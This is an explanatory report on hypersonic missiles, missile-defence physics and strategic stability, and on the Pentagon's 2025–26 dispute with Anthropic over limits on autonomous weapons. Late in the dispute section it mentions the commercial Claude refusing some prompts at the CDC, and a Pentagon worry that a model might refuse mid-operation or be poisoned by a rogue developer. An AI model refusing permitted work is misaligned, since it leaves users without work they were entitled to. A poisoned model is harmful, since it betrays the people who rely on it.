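# Hypersonic weapons and AI-assisted missile defence: the military case and the risks to stability

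## Missiles, missile defence and strategic stability

Hypersonic weapons are missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound (Mach 5, or about 1.7 kilometres per second) and manoeuvre inside the atmosphere for much of their flight. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Missile Defense* (2025), Russia reportedly fielded its first in December 2019 and China probably had some by 2020. Missile defence, the effort to destroy missiles in flight, needs sensors to find and track them, interceptors (missiles that destroy other missiles or their warheads) and a command network to connect the two.

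Military officials argue that hypersonic weapons fly so low, so fast and on such unpredictable paths that only artificial intelligence (AI) can sort and intercept them in time. Judging this argument requires some knowledge of physics, and also some knowledge of nuclear strategy, because a defence that makes one country safer can make a nuclear-armed rival feel less safe.

### Four ways to deliver a warhead

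A ballistic missile is the simplest case. Its rocket burns for a few minutes and releases a warhead, which coasts in an arc to its target. On the most fuel-efficient arc to a target 10,000 kilometres away, the warhead climbs to about 1,500 kilometres, according to *Hypersonic Weapons*, a 2023 comparison by Wright and Tracy, two analysts who model missile flight. The warhead cannot steer once the rocket has burned out, so a defender who tracks it for a while can work out where it will land. An attacker can shorten the flight by flattening the arc (a "depressed trajectory"), but this takes a more powerful rocket.

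A manoeuvring re-entry vehicle follows a ballistic path until the last part of its descent, where the air is thick enough for fins or flaps to steer it. The warhead can then swerve, home on a target or shift its aim by hundreds of kilometres. Russia's air-launched Kinzhal, often listed as a hypersonic weapon, is a ballistic missile of this type that steers with fins as it re-enters.

A glide vehicle also starts on a rocket, but it re-enters the atmosphere early, pulls up and glides unpowered towards its target, using lift from its body. The United States tested one such glider, the HTV-2, in 2010 and 2011. Its planned course was about 7,600 kilometres long, and it was to glide below an altitude of 50 kilometres for about 60 per cent of that distance. A manoeuvring re-entry vehicle on a long-range shot would spend well under 10 per cent of its path below that altitude.

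To turn, the glider rolls so that part of its lift pulls it sideways. Tracy, Wright and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantification of Hypersonic Missile Capabilities using the Hypersonic Glide Vehicle Simulator* that, with less lift holding it up, the glider sinks into denser air, where greater drag reduces its speed and range. It slows even when it flies straight. Wright and Tracy estimate that a glider that starts at about Mach 13 slows to about Mach 10 after 1,000 kilometres.

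A hypersonic cruise missile uses a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel with oxygen from the oncoming air. A scramjet works only above about Mach 4, so a rocket must first bring the missile up to speed. According to *Hypersonic Cruise Missiles* (Wright and Tracy, 2024), a scramjet burning ordinary jet-type fuels stops producing useful thrust at Mach 7 or 8. In a 2013 test, the American X-51A flew at about Mach 5 near 20 kilometres altitude, and its engine ran for three and a half minutes. Because the engine offsets drag, a hypersonic cruise missile can hold its speed and turn more freely than a glider.

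| | Path | Typical altitude | Speed | When it can steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | High arc, mostly through space at long range | Up to about 1,500 km on a 10,000 km shot | About Mach 23 at intercontinental range | Only while the rocket burns |
| Manoeuvring re-entry vehicle | The same arc, sometimes flattened | As above until the final descent | Mach 5–12 at regional range, near Mach 20 at the longest | In the last part of the descent |
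| Glide vehicle | Rocket boost, early re-entry, long glide, dive | 30–40 km in the glide at regional range | Starts near Mach 5–12 at regional range, Mach 20 or so at the longest; slows throughout | Throughout the glide and the dive |
| Hypersonic cruise missile | Rocket boost, then powered level flight | 20–30 km | About Mach 5–7 | Throughout powered flight |

"Hypersonic" is a poor label because the fastest weapon in the table is the ordinary long-range ballistic warhead. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Slowing the Hypersonic Arms Race* points out that ballistic missiles have flown at such speeds for more than half a century. A glider on the same rocket reaches the same top speed, but loses 10 to 20 per cent of it in the pull-up and then more to drag. Even a manoeuvring re-entry vehicle on a flattened arc can reach the target sooner than a glider. The Congressional Research Service's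 *Defense Primer* (2026) on boost-glide weapons identifies the distinguishing feature of gliders as "their ability to maneuver and change course" after they separate from the rocket.

The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives*, a 2023 study of American missiles for Congress, concluded that ballistic missiles with manoeuvrable warheads would probably get through defences about as often as hypersonic ones and would cost less. Buying 300 and keeping them for 20 years would cost $13.4 billion, against $17.9 billion for the hypersonic missiles. The exception was an enemy with highly effective long-range defences, which no likely American adversary had. The United States does have long-range interceptors, though their effectiveness is uncertain, so Russia and China have more reason to pay extra for hypersonic gliders.

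### Where a defence can intercept

Engineers divide a missile's flight into phases, each requiring different equipment. The durations here are for intercontinental missiles and come from the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2022), a study by a panel of physicists.

The boost phase, while the rocket burns, lasts three to five minutes. The missile is bright and has not yet released its warhead, but an interceptor has to be close by to reach it in time. Proposals therefore put interceptors on aircraft near the launch site or on satellites. Satellites keep moving, so most are out of range at any moment and the defence needs a large number of them. The Congressional Budget Office drew up a notional design for Golden Dome, the programme that President Trump ordered in January 2025 to defend US territory against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. The design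 uses 7,800 satellites to deal with up to ten intercontinental missiles launched almost together, as reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

The next phase is midcourse, the coast through space, which lasts 20 to 30 minutes on a flight from North Korea to the continental United States. That is ample time by the standards of missile defence. But in a vacuum a light decoy and a heavy warhead follow the same path, along with spent rocket stages and scraps of insulation, which makes it hard to pick out the real warhead, a task called discrimination. The American interceptors for this phase are the 44 of the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system, in Alaska and California, and the ship-launched SM-3. They are "hit-to-kill" weapons, which carry no explosive warhead and destroy the target by running into it. Their infrared sensors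 overheat in thick air, so they cannot engage anything below about 100 kilometres.

For a glide vehicle, the glide replaces much of the midcourse phase, and current defences have a gap there. THAAD, a US Army system that works at the edge of the atmosphere, cannot intercept targets below about 40 kilometres, and gliders slower than about Mach 10 fly lower than that. Patriot, the best-known short-range system, works below that height but protects only an area a few tens of kilometres in radius, so it can intercept only gliders that come close. The United States is developing a Glide Phase Interceptor to fill the gap. Congress has told the Pentagon to have a first version working by the end of 2029, though the Congressional Research Service notes reports of a delay to 2035.

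The terminal phase is the final descent, which lasts less than a minute for an intercontinental warhead. Air resistance strips away the light decoys, which makes the warhead easier to identify, but the interceptor must already be positioned near whatever it is protecting. Patriot and the Navy's SM-6 work in this phase.

Three kinds of sensor feed these weapons. Infrared satellites in high orbit detect the heat of a launch. Ground and ship radars track objects precisely but cannot detect anything below the horizon, so they pick up a low-flying glider much later than a warhead high in space, which leaves less time to respond. Newer satellites in low orbit are meant to cover the gap by tracking the glider's own heat. That heat is faint. Mike Griffin, a former Pentagon research chief, has described hypersonic targets as 10 to 20 times dimmer than what the United States normally tracks from geostationary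 orbit. In a March 2025 test, data from one such low-orbit sensor supported a simulated engagement of a manoeuvring target. Officials want AI to turn data like these into a decision to fire, through the chain of steps known as the engagement sequence.

### Why a shield can look like a threat

Nuclear-armed states deter one another largely by the prospect of retaliation. This requires a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of a state's nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate with them. Strategic stability is the condition in which nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first (crisis stability) or to build up their forces against one another (arms-race stability). The Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome* (2025) uses these two terms, which are the usual ones.

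A missile defence too thin to protect a state from a full attack could still weaken an enemy's retaliation if that state struck first. Suppose state A has 300 warheads that can reach state B, and B has interceptors able to stop 25. Against all 300, B's defence is close to useless. But if B attacked first and destroyed nine-tenths of A's force, 30 warheads would be left, and the same interceptors might stop most of them. A has to plan for that possibility whether or not B intends to strike first.

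Kimball's *Golden Dome*, an article for the Arms Control Association, argues that strategic defences can upset stability even though they will never reliably protect the whole United States. The American Physical Society panel also noted that rivals react to a defence against nuclear missiles straight away, although it gives decisive protection only once it is nearly perfect.

The United States has answered that its existing system is too small to worry Russia or China and is aimed at North Korea and Iran. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on ballistic missile defence sets out the official case that defences make an attacker doubt a small, coercive strike would work, reassure allies, and may be less escalatory to use than offensive weapons. This case has some merit, since a leader who can shoot down a single missile has an option besides accepting the strike or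 retaliating. But the assurance about size has become less convincing. In 2016 Congress struck the word "limited" from its description of the threat that homeland defence should meet, and the 2025 order behind Golden Dome explicitly names "peer" adversaries. In May 2025 Russia and China jointly accused the United States of seeking to undermine their ability to retaliate.

Supporters of Golden Dome dispute the idea of strategic stability itself. In *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity*, an essay published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Clayton Swope and Melissa Dalton object that the term has no agreed definition and that nobody can measure it objectively. They add that the idea presumes rivals who want balance, whereas China has tripled its nuclear arsenal since 2020 and Russia is fielding new kinds of nuclear weapon. They are right that the term is vague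 and that rivals' complaints are partly self-serving. Yet they also grant that China and Russia may develop weapons to get past the shield and secure their second strike, which is the reaction critics worry about. Swope and Dalton think the shield is worth having anyway, so the dispute is over how large that reaction would be and how much of it would have happened without the shield.

### Escalation by accident and by misjudgement

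A conflict can escalate without anyone wanting it to. Accidental escalation starts with a technical fault or an unauthorised or mistaken action. For example, a software error makes a missile battery fire on a neighbour's aircraft, and the neighbour shoots back. Inadvertent escalation starts with a deliberate act whose effect on the other side nobody foresaw. *Assessing the Dangers* (Klare, 2023) describes one way this could happen. A country uses a cyberattack to cut the communications links that control its enemy's conventional forces, but the same links also serve the enemy's nuclear forces. The enemy believes that a nuclear attack has begun and launches.

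The difference matters for automation because the remedies differ. Better testing can make accidents rarer, but it won't reassure an adversary who is frightened by a system that works exactly as intended.

### Who decides to fire, and what

People can have three degrees of control over a shot. In the strictest arrangement, often called "in the loop", the system proposes a target and a person must approve each shot. In the second, "on the loop", the system fires by itself unless a person stops it. In the loosest, "out of the loop", it fires and nobody is in a position to intervene. Autonomous engagement means that a system selects and fires at a target without a person approving that particular shot, so it includes the second and third arrangements. Supervision also requires enough time to step in, and an operator who sees a target two seconds before the system fires has little chance of stopping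 it. Even in the loosest arrangement, a person switches the system on and sets the area it covers and the kinds of target it may attack.

All of this concerns the decision to fire an interceptor, which is different from the decision to order nuclear retaliation. Arguments about "AI and missile defence" go wrong when they confuse the two. An interceptor fired in error may hit nothing or bring down an airliner, but a retaliatory launch in error starts a nuclear war. One can favour automating interceptors and oppose automating retaliation, as senior officers do. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, told Klare in 2019 that nobody was keener on military AI than he was, but that he would pause over nuclear command and control.

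The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to retaliate against a nuclear attack, not to intercept missiles. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how it worked. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to watch for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one, it checked for a live communications link to the leadership. If the link was dead, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker, so a person still had to take the last step.

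Governments automate interception for speed, but they might automate retaliation to make their threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz tested that idea in survey experiments with British members of Parliament and the public, using a fictional Russian invasion of Estonia. They found some support for it, but the results were inconsistent across their samples.

The decisions to intercept and to retaliate also have different deadlines. A government must intercept a warhead before it lands, but it can wait hours or days to retaliate if the weapons for it survive. A government that doubts they would survive may plan to launch on warning, which means firing its nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before the attacking warheads arrive. It then has only minutes to decide whether to retaliate, too, and may be relying on the same early-warning sensors that cue its interceptors.

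## The argument for automating missile defence

Emil Michael has made the best-known case for letting software fire interceptors. Michael, a former Uber executive, is the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering and took over its AI work in August 2025. In early March 2026 he gave two long interviews about a contract dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In both he used the example of a hypersonic missile to argue that the company's restrictions were unreasonable.

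### Ninety seconds

In *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026), an episode of the All-In podcast, Michael described a Chinese hypersonic missile climbing after launch. He said the United States has "90 seconds before it separates" and wants to hit it from space in that time, because afterwards nobody can tell the payload from the decoys. A person could not react in time and might not be able to pick out the target by eye. Michael called letting a machine take this shot "a pretty low risk thing", because it happens in space and the target is an incoming weapon.

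In the podcast version, the 90 seconds is the time left to hit the missile before its payload comes off the rocket, not the time until the missile lands. A defence that missed this window might get other chances to shoot, though at a harder target. Michael left this detail out of his other interview, with Pirate Wires (2026), where a barrage is coming in at hypersonic speed and "we have 90 seconds to act". SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* likewise mentions only 90 seconds to respond. A reader of either could easily think that the missile would land when the 90 seconds ran out.

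Michael told Pirate Wires that weapons based in orbit need automation because nobody can station people there to see, target and shoot. He said the AI would judge whether an object was a decoy, a warhead or the missile body, and choose a weapon to suit the trajectory.

On the podcast he described a scale of risk for autonomous weapons and did not argue for using them everywhere. A laser that fires at a drone and misses does little harm, but a weapon used in a densely populated area could do a great deal. He said the Pentagon would not yet consider a system ready if it put civilians at real risk. He placed missile defence at the safe end of the scale, next to a laser that protects a base full of sleeping soldiers from drones, and asked who could oppose that. Missile defence is a good example for his argument because a machine's speed matters most there and few bystanders are nearby.

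### Golden Dome

Michael had Golden Dome in mind. The order behind it called for an overall design to defend against every form of missile attack "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", as the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) recounts. It also called for ways to defeat missiles before launch and in the boost phase, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Boost Phase Missile Defense from Space Virtual Transcript* (2025).

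Interceptors fired from orbit would be used for boost-phase defence. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) calls these space-based interceptors the most contentious part of the Golden Dome programme.

The Pentagon gave no public details of how it would carry out the order until 17 September 2026, when General Guetlein, the Space Force officer in charge, announced two stages. By 2028 the programme is to connect existing capabilities to defend against a "decapitation" strike (a surprise attack on the country's leaders) and an attack by a rogue state. By 2035 it is to add next-generation technologies, including directed energy (lasers and similar weapons), new communications and sensors, and quantum devices.

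Michael's scenario depends on hardware that does not exist yet. The Arms Control Association reports that 12 contractors had passed a first round of ground tests for space-based interceptors by August 2026, which Guetlein described as settling the design and testing components. Flight tests are due to begin in 2027, and large production contracts would follow only if Guetlein's office judged the idea feasible. The 2028 stage might well cover a Chinese missile aimed at the White House, but the weapons available to stop it would be on land and at sea.

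### The question put to Anthropic

Michael had tried the missile scenario on Anthropic months before the podcast. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for the Pentagon's use of Claude had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake might be.

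Albergotti (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that in early December 2025 Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic would refuse to help, because of its rule on autonomous weapons, if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and the company's models could stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. People familiar with Anthropic's view said it had offered an exemption for missile defence. A spokesman called the first account "patently false" and said that every version of the company's proposed contract would have allowed "missile defense and similar uses".

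A second version appears in *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*, a Washington Post story published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Here the weapon is an intercontinental ballistic missile, the meeting takes place in January 2026, and a defence official summarises Amodei's answer as "You could call us and we'd work it out." Anthropic denied this too. The story treats the meeting as the one Albergotti had already reported, so this is probably the same conversation retold with a different missile and date. The two missiles pose different problems for a defender, but nobody in the dispute seems to have considered the difference important.

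The two sides, both interested parties, disagree about the phone call, but both say that Anthropic was willing to allow some use of Claude to automate missile defence. Michael told Pirate Wires that Anthropic's people had said "maybe that's an exception" and had asked him to call whenever he needed another, and that 20 people in the room could confirm it. He also said the company was amenable on Golden Dome. Albergotti reports that Amodei repeated the offer to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 24 February 2026, saying that the Pentagon could use Claude to automate missile defence.

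Anthropic lost the contract despite the offer. Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February for accepting "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused. That day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of defence work. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to the Pentagon's terms, according to Michael.

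In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different statute. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. By early September, before the appeals court ruled, the Pentagon had already moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other suppliers, according to The Next Web's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026).

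### The argument in six steps

Michael made his case in conversation and never set it out formally. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. An attack may leave only about 90 seconds in which to act.
2. People cannot sort the real target from the decoys and assign a weapon to it in that time.
3. AI can.
4. A mistaken shot costs little, because it happens in space and the target is an incoming weapon.
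5. So the system should fire without a person approving each shot.
6. So AI developers should set no limits of their own on military use.

The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that the interceptors work. Deciding faster to fire an interceptor gains nothing if it will miss. In his version for Pirate Wires, Michael supposes that "there's a safe way to take it out". That assumption is reasonable in a thought experiment about contract terms, but not in an argument about what to build.

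The first two steps depend on more than the length of the window. Detecting and tracking the missile takes up part of any window, and the interceptor's flight takes up more. If those took 60 of the 90 seconds, people and software would have 30 seconds for everything else. Michael also gives two separate reasons why a person would fail: people react too slowly, and they may be unable to tell the objects apart. Automation is an obvious answer to the first problem, but it helps with the second only if the sensor data contain a difference between the objects, such as a decoy and a warhead.

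"AI" in the third step could mean several things, including a general-purpose language model like the one Anthropic sells, or software that tracks objects through infrared and radar data. These are different kinds of product, so evidence that one performs well is not evidence about the other.

The claim that mistakes do little harm assumes that the AI has correctly recognised an attack. Michael speaks of trying to hit "something that's trying to hit you", and his comparison with the laser and the drone considers only a miss. A worse mistake would be to hit a rocket that was not attacking anyone, such as one carrying a satellite. It also matters where the interception happens. Speaking of missile defences in general on the same podcast, Michael said you would ideally hit a weapon while "it's still over their land". An interceptor that did this in error might destroy a Chinese rocket over China.

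Even if all of this holds, it would justify only letting a system fire by itself once someone has switched it on. It would not show that nobody should be able to stop the system, or that software should decide when to switch it on. Nor does the argument extend to nuclear retaliation. A senior defence official told the Washington Post that the Pentagon still requires a human in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons.

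The following sections examine the factual premises: how much time a missile leaves defenders, what AI can do in that time, whether interceptors hit their targets, and how much harm a mistake could do. The sixth step is a claim about contracts, and the dispute with Anthropic is already enough to judge it.

### From autonomous firing to unlimited use

The sixth step does not follow even if the first five are true. A company can agree that interceptors should fire by themselves and still refuse to let its model choose which people to kill on a battlefield. Anthropic says it took roughly this position. Its other limit, on mass surveillance of Americans, has nothing to do with reaction times.

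Michael answers that case-by-case exceptions are unworkable at the Pentagon's scale. By his account, he would describe a scenario such as a hypersonic missile attack, Anthropic would grant an exception, and he would then have to think of another, such as a drone swarm. He said on the podcast that he could not foresee every use of AI over the next 20 years, and told Pirate Wires that he could not foresee every exception a department of three million people would need. Another Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." Michael wanted a single rule allowing any lawful use, with Congress and the Pentagon's own policies setting the limits.

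This is a serious argument, and it does not depend on hypersonic missiles. It is strongest against the contracts that Michael says he inherited, whose 25 pages of terms forbade using the model to plan a strike or even to move a satellite. It also has some force against the two limits that Anthropic kept. An interceptor that fires by itself and a laser that shoots down drones unprompted are both autonomous weapons in the ordinary sense. A ban on autonomous weapons therefore has to name each permitted system or describe the permitted group loosely, and lawyers could argue at length about which uses are "similar" to missile defence. Staff who have a general-purpose model on their computers will also think of new uses faster than anyone can amend a contract.

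The argument is weaker for missile defence itself, because engineers would spend years connecting and testing a model before Golden Dome relied on it, which is ample time to settle the terms of its use. Forgetting an exception in those terms would not physically block a shot either. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limits in Anthropic's usage policy were purely contractual, and that the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used its model.

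A clause permitting all lawful uses would not by itself change how a model behaves, so a model might still refuse a request because of its training. In a similar case in 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The Pentagon would have to find such refusals by testing and have the developer train them out, which requires the developer's cooperation.

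Michael also worried about Anthropic's cooperation. After American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir, the contractor that supplied Claude to the Pentagon, whether the operation had used its model. Anthropic called the inquiry routine, but according to *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026), Michael took it as a warning that the software might fail or refuse during the next operation, or that a rogue developer might "poison the model". No military should accept a weapon that its supplier can disable in wartime, but the California court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor access to its models once they were running in national security systems, and the government had backed away from its claim that the company did.

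Michael wants to reduce dependence by having several suppliers, all on the same terms. This protects against one of them failing or walking away, whatever limits are in their contracts. It would not help with a use that all of them had ruled out, which is the best reason for the Pentagon to care about the terms as well as the number of suppliers. That reason does not settle who should write the terms. Albergotti cites an argument from the legal publication Lawfare that Congress should set the rules for military AI, instead of leaving a defence secretary and a chief executive to haggle over them. Michael said on the podcast that he would be happy for Congress to act.

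## How much time a hypersonic missile leaves

Emil Michael's first premise is that an attack may leave only about 90 seconds to act. The time available depends on the missile's speed and its distance when a sensor first detects it. The physics of gliding largely determines the speed. The detection distance depends on the defender's equipment, and a country with infrared satellites can detect the missile much farther away than one with a single radar.

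### Why a glider keeps slowing down

A body moving through air can produce lift, which acts at right angles to its motion and holds it up, and always produces drag, which slows it. The lift-to-drag ratio (L/D) is the lift produced per unit of drag. An ordinary subsonic aircraft can reach 15 to 20. Hypersonic gliders have much lower ratios. The American HTV-2 achieved about 2.6 in its tests, according to Wright and Tracy, against a planned 3.5 to 4. The cone-shaped glider that the US Army and Navy have developed probably achieves about 2.2.

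A glider has no engine, so drag steadily slows it down. The rate depends partly on the curvature of the Earth, because the faster a glider follows that curve, the less lift it needs to stay up. An object circling just above the surface at 7.9 kilometres per second, with no air in the way, would be in orbit and need no lift at all. At 6 km/s, this effect offsets about 58 per cent of a glider's weight, and lift has to support only the rest. At 2 km/s, it offsets 6 per cent. With a lift-to-drag ratio of 2.6, a glider slowing from 6 km/s to 2 km/s therefore loses about 1.6 metres per second of speed every second at the start and about 3.5 near the end.

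Adding up these losses gives the distance a glider covers in straight, steady flight while it slows from one speed to another:

s = (R/2) (L/D) ln[(1 − v_f²/gR) / (1 − v_i²/gR)]

Here R is the Earth's radius (about 6,370 km), g is gravitational acceleration, v_i and v_f are the starting and final speeds, and ln is the natural logarithm. The product gR is the square of that orbital speed, about 62.4 km²/s². For a glider with an L/D of 2.6 that slows from 6 to 2 km/s, the expression in square brackets is 0.936 divided by 0.423, or 2.21, and its logarithm is 0.79. Multiplying by 2.6 and by half the Earth's radius gives a glide of about 6,600 km, which lasts roughly 26 minutes.

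Tracy and Wright had earlier built a fuller simulation, described in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (2021). It tracked a one-tonne glider based on the HTV-2 step by step through a standard atmosphere. Starting at 6 km/s, the glider lost half its speed in 6,000 km. The formula gives 5,800 km for the same case.

All this is based on one American test vehicle, and Russian or Chinese gliders may have a better L/D. That would probably have little effect on warning time. Wright and Tracy calculated that a higher L/D lengthens a glider's range but barely changes its flight time to a given target, because a glider with a lower L/D has to start faster to reach the target.

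A glider loses more speed when it turns, because it sinks into thicker air as it banks. Air density roughly doubles with every 5 km of descent, and drag rises with it. Turning takes a large push because the glider is moving so fast. At 4 km/s, a turn of only 25 degrees requires a sideways speed of 1.7 km/s.

Wright and Tracy calculated what happens when a glider at Mach 10 turns 30 degrees to go around something and then 30 degrees back. Mach 10 is about 3 km/s at these heights, where sound travels more slowly than at sea level. The first turn takes 235 km and slows the glider to 2.4 km/s. The second takes another 140 km and slows it to 1.9 km/s. By the time it has slowed to Mach 5, it has flown about 565 km, compared with 985 km in a straight glide, and has moved sideways by only about 100 km.

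Hypersonic missiles with engines lose less range when they turn than gliders do. In their study of cruise missiles, Wright and Tracy compared a scramjet missile modelled on the X-51A with a glider of the same range, about 660 km. A 60-degree turn spread over three minutes reduced the glider's range by about 40 per cent and the cruise missile's by 11 per cent. But the cruise missile was slower. On a straight course, it took 6.6 minutes from booster burnout to reach the target, compared with 5.1 for the glider.

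### From launch to impact

Tracy and Wright compared a long-range glider with a ballistic missile on the same rocket, with payloads of equal mass. The glider started its glide ten minutes into the flight, 3,100 km from the launch site, at 6.1 km/s. It took about 25 minutes to cover the distance from western Russia to the eastern United States, slightly less than a ballistic missile on the usual high arc and slightly more than one on a flattened arc. The equal masses favoured the glider, since a single modern nuclear warhead can weigh half a tonne or less. With that load, the ballistic missile on the flattened arc covered 8,500 km in about 21 minutes.

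These numbers contradict what the head of US Strategic Command told the Senate in 2019. Asked how long a Russian glider would need to reach the United States, he said that a ballistic missile takes roughly 30 minutes and that a hypersonic weapon could take half that, depending on where it was launched. Tracy and Wright point out that this difference comes entirely from the launch site. A glider that arrives in 15 minutes has started much closer, and a ballistic missile fired from the same place would also take less than 30 minutes.

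At regional ranges, the natural alternative to a hypersonic glider is the manoeuvring re-entry vehicle, a ballistic warhead that steers only at the end of its flight. Wright and Tracy compared the two, assuming the same mass and aerodynamics for both and a moderately flattened arc for the ballistic vehicle. A glider that had slowed to Mach 5 by the time it dived took about 20 per cent longer than the ballistic vehicle over 1,000 km, and about 30 per cent longer over 2,000 to 3,000 km.

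A good short-range defence can also intercept a glider that slow. To hit a dodging target reliably, an interceptor needs two to three times the target's sideways acceleration, and the sideways acceleration a vehicle can achieve in air grows with the square of its speed. Wright and Tracy conclude that the newest Patriot interceptor, whose speed they estimate at about Mach 6, cannot be expected to catch much faster gliders. A glider has to begin its dive at about Mach 10 to stay above Mach 6 for most of the way down.

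Keeping up that much speed takes a heavy rocket. If an aircraft can carry no more than about 3,000 kg, it must be within about 400 km of the target to launch a 700 kg glider that still dives at Mach 9. It could launch a manoeuvring re-entry vehicle of the same mass from about 1,000 km. At 3,000 km the fast glider has the advantage, needing a total of 6,200 kg against 7,600 kg for the re-entry vehicle, unless designers can make the re-entry vehicle lighter. Wright and Tracy think this is likely because it spends so little time in the heat. Scramjet missiles can't reach the necessary speed, so short-range defences have a fair chance against them.

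### What a radar near the target sees

The farthest point at which a ground radar can see an object at height h lies along a line that just grazes the Earth's surface, and for low heights Pythagoras's theorem gives the distance as √(2Rh). For a vehicle at 30 km this is about 620 km. (Air bends radar beams slightly, which adds a little, and hills take some away.)

A vehicle holding 3 km/s covers 620 km in roughly 200 seconds. A glider that starts at that speed would take nearer 240 seconds, because drag would slow it to about 2.2 km/s. At 1.5 km/s the same distance takes about 400 seconds, but only a cruise missile, whose engine maintains its speed, could cover it. Tracy and Wright estimate that a glider that has slowed to 1.6 km/s can travel only about 400 km further, so it would come down before it reached the radar.

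A particular radar may not detect a small object as soon as it clears the horizon. Wright and Tracy assume detection at about 400 km or more in one passage and within about 500 km in another. A vehicle that holds 3 km/s covers 400 km in about 130 seconds.

A cruise missile flies lower, so it appears later. At 20 km altitude the horizon is about 500 km away, which leaves 280 seconds at Mach 6, still more than the fast glider allows.

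Radar can detect ballistic warheads much sooner. A warhead on an efficient arc to a target 8,100 km away climbs well above 1,000 km, and a sufficiently powerful radar at the target could first see it about 3,700 km away, some 13 minutes before impact. (The simple square root is inaccurate at such heights, so this figure uses the full geometry.) A ballistic missile with a range of 1,000 km climbs to about 250 km, and a radar near its target can follow it for most of its seven- or eight-minute flight. The worry about hypersonic weapons is well founded at this range, because a glider fired over the same 1,000 km stays below the horizon for much of the way, and a defender who has only that radar loses perhaps half the warning.

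Defenders can gain time simply by putting another radar farther forward. A ship's radar 300 km ahead of the target, in the direction of the attack, detects a 3 km/s glider about 100 seconds earlier than a radar at the target.

### What infrared satellites add

Satellites look down from above, so the horizon hardly limits what they can detect. They can detect the launch of an intercontinental glider because it rides on the same kind of rocket as an intercontinental ballistic missile, with an equally bright exhaust. They may also detect the glider itself, because friction and compression heat its skin. Tracy and Wright's model gives surface temperatures of roughly 1,300 to 1,950 kelvin along the top of a glider at 5.4 km/s, whereas a ballistic warhead coasting through space is usually below 300 kelvin.

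To find out whether satellites could detect the glider, Tracy and Wright compared its brightness with the sensitivity of two American systems. They measured brightness in kilowatts per steradian (kW/sr), the power that an object radiates into a given cone of directions. The older system, the Defense Support Program (DSP), dates from the 1970s and needs about 20 kW/sr in its narrow band of wavelengths. A glider that begins at 6 km/s stays above that level until it has slowed to 3.5 km/s, which takes 19 minutes and covers about three-quarters of its maximum range. The newer system, SBIRS, detects a wider band, and Tracy and Wright assumed that it needs 6 kW/sr. It would lose the glider only once the glider had slowed to 1.6 km/s. The glider could then travel at most 200 km sideways and 400 km forwards, so it could land anywhere in an area about the size of Pennsylvania.

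This appears to contradict Mike Griffin's remark that hypersonic targets are 10 to 20 times dimmer than the usual ones. The head of the Missile Defense Agency likewise told the Senate in 2019 that the country needed new satellites to detect them. Tracy and Wright reply that such statements compare the glider with a rocket's exhaust, when they should compare it with the faintest target the sensor can detect. The two sides' numbers can both be right, since a large exhaust plume emits more than 1,000 kW/sr, and a twentieth of that is 50 kW/sr, still above both thresholds. This calculation is rough because the figures cover different wavelengths. Tracy and Wright also think that officials framed it this way to win support for a new satellite network, but the technical point does not depend on the officials' motives.

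Their estimate still has weaknesses. The real sensitivity of SBIRS is not public, so they used a figure from a 2004 study of a hypothetical system built from commercial parts. They based the DSP threshold on how well its satellites detected Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. They also assumed a view from directly overhead. Near the poles, where a missile from Russia to the United States might well fly, a DSP satellite would view the glider at an angle, which could reduce its signal by up to half.

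A bigger limitation is that Wright and Tracy modelled a large, fast glider. They acknowledge that slower gliders are cooler and therefore dimmer. A regional glider that starts at Mach 10, or 3 km/s, would be too dim, from the start of its glide, for DSP to detect, even if it were as big as the HTV-2. SBIRS would still detect it under their assumptions, but by a smaller margin.

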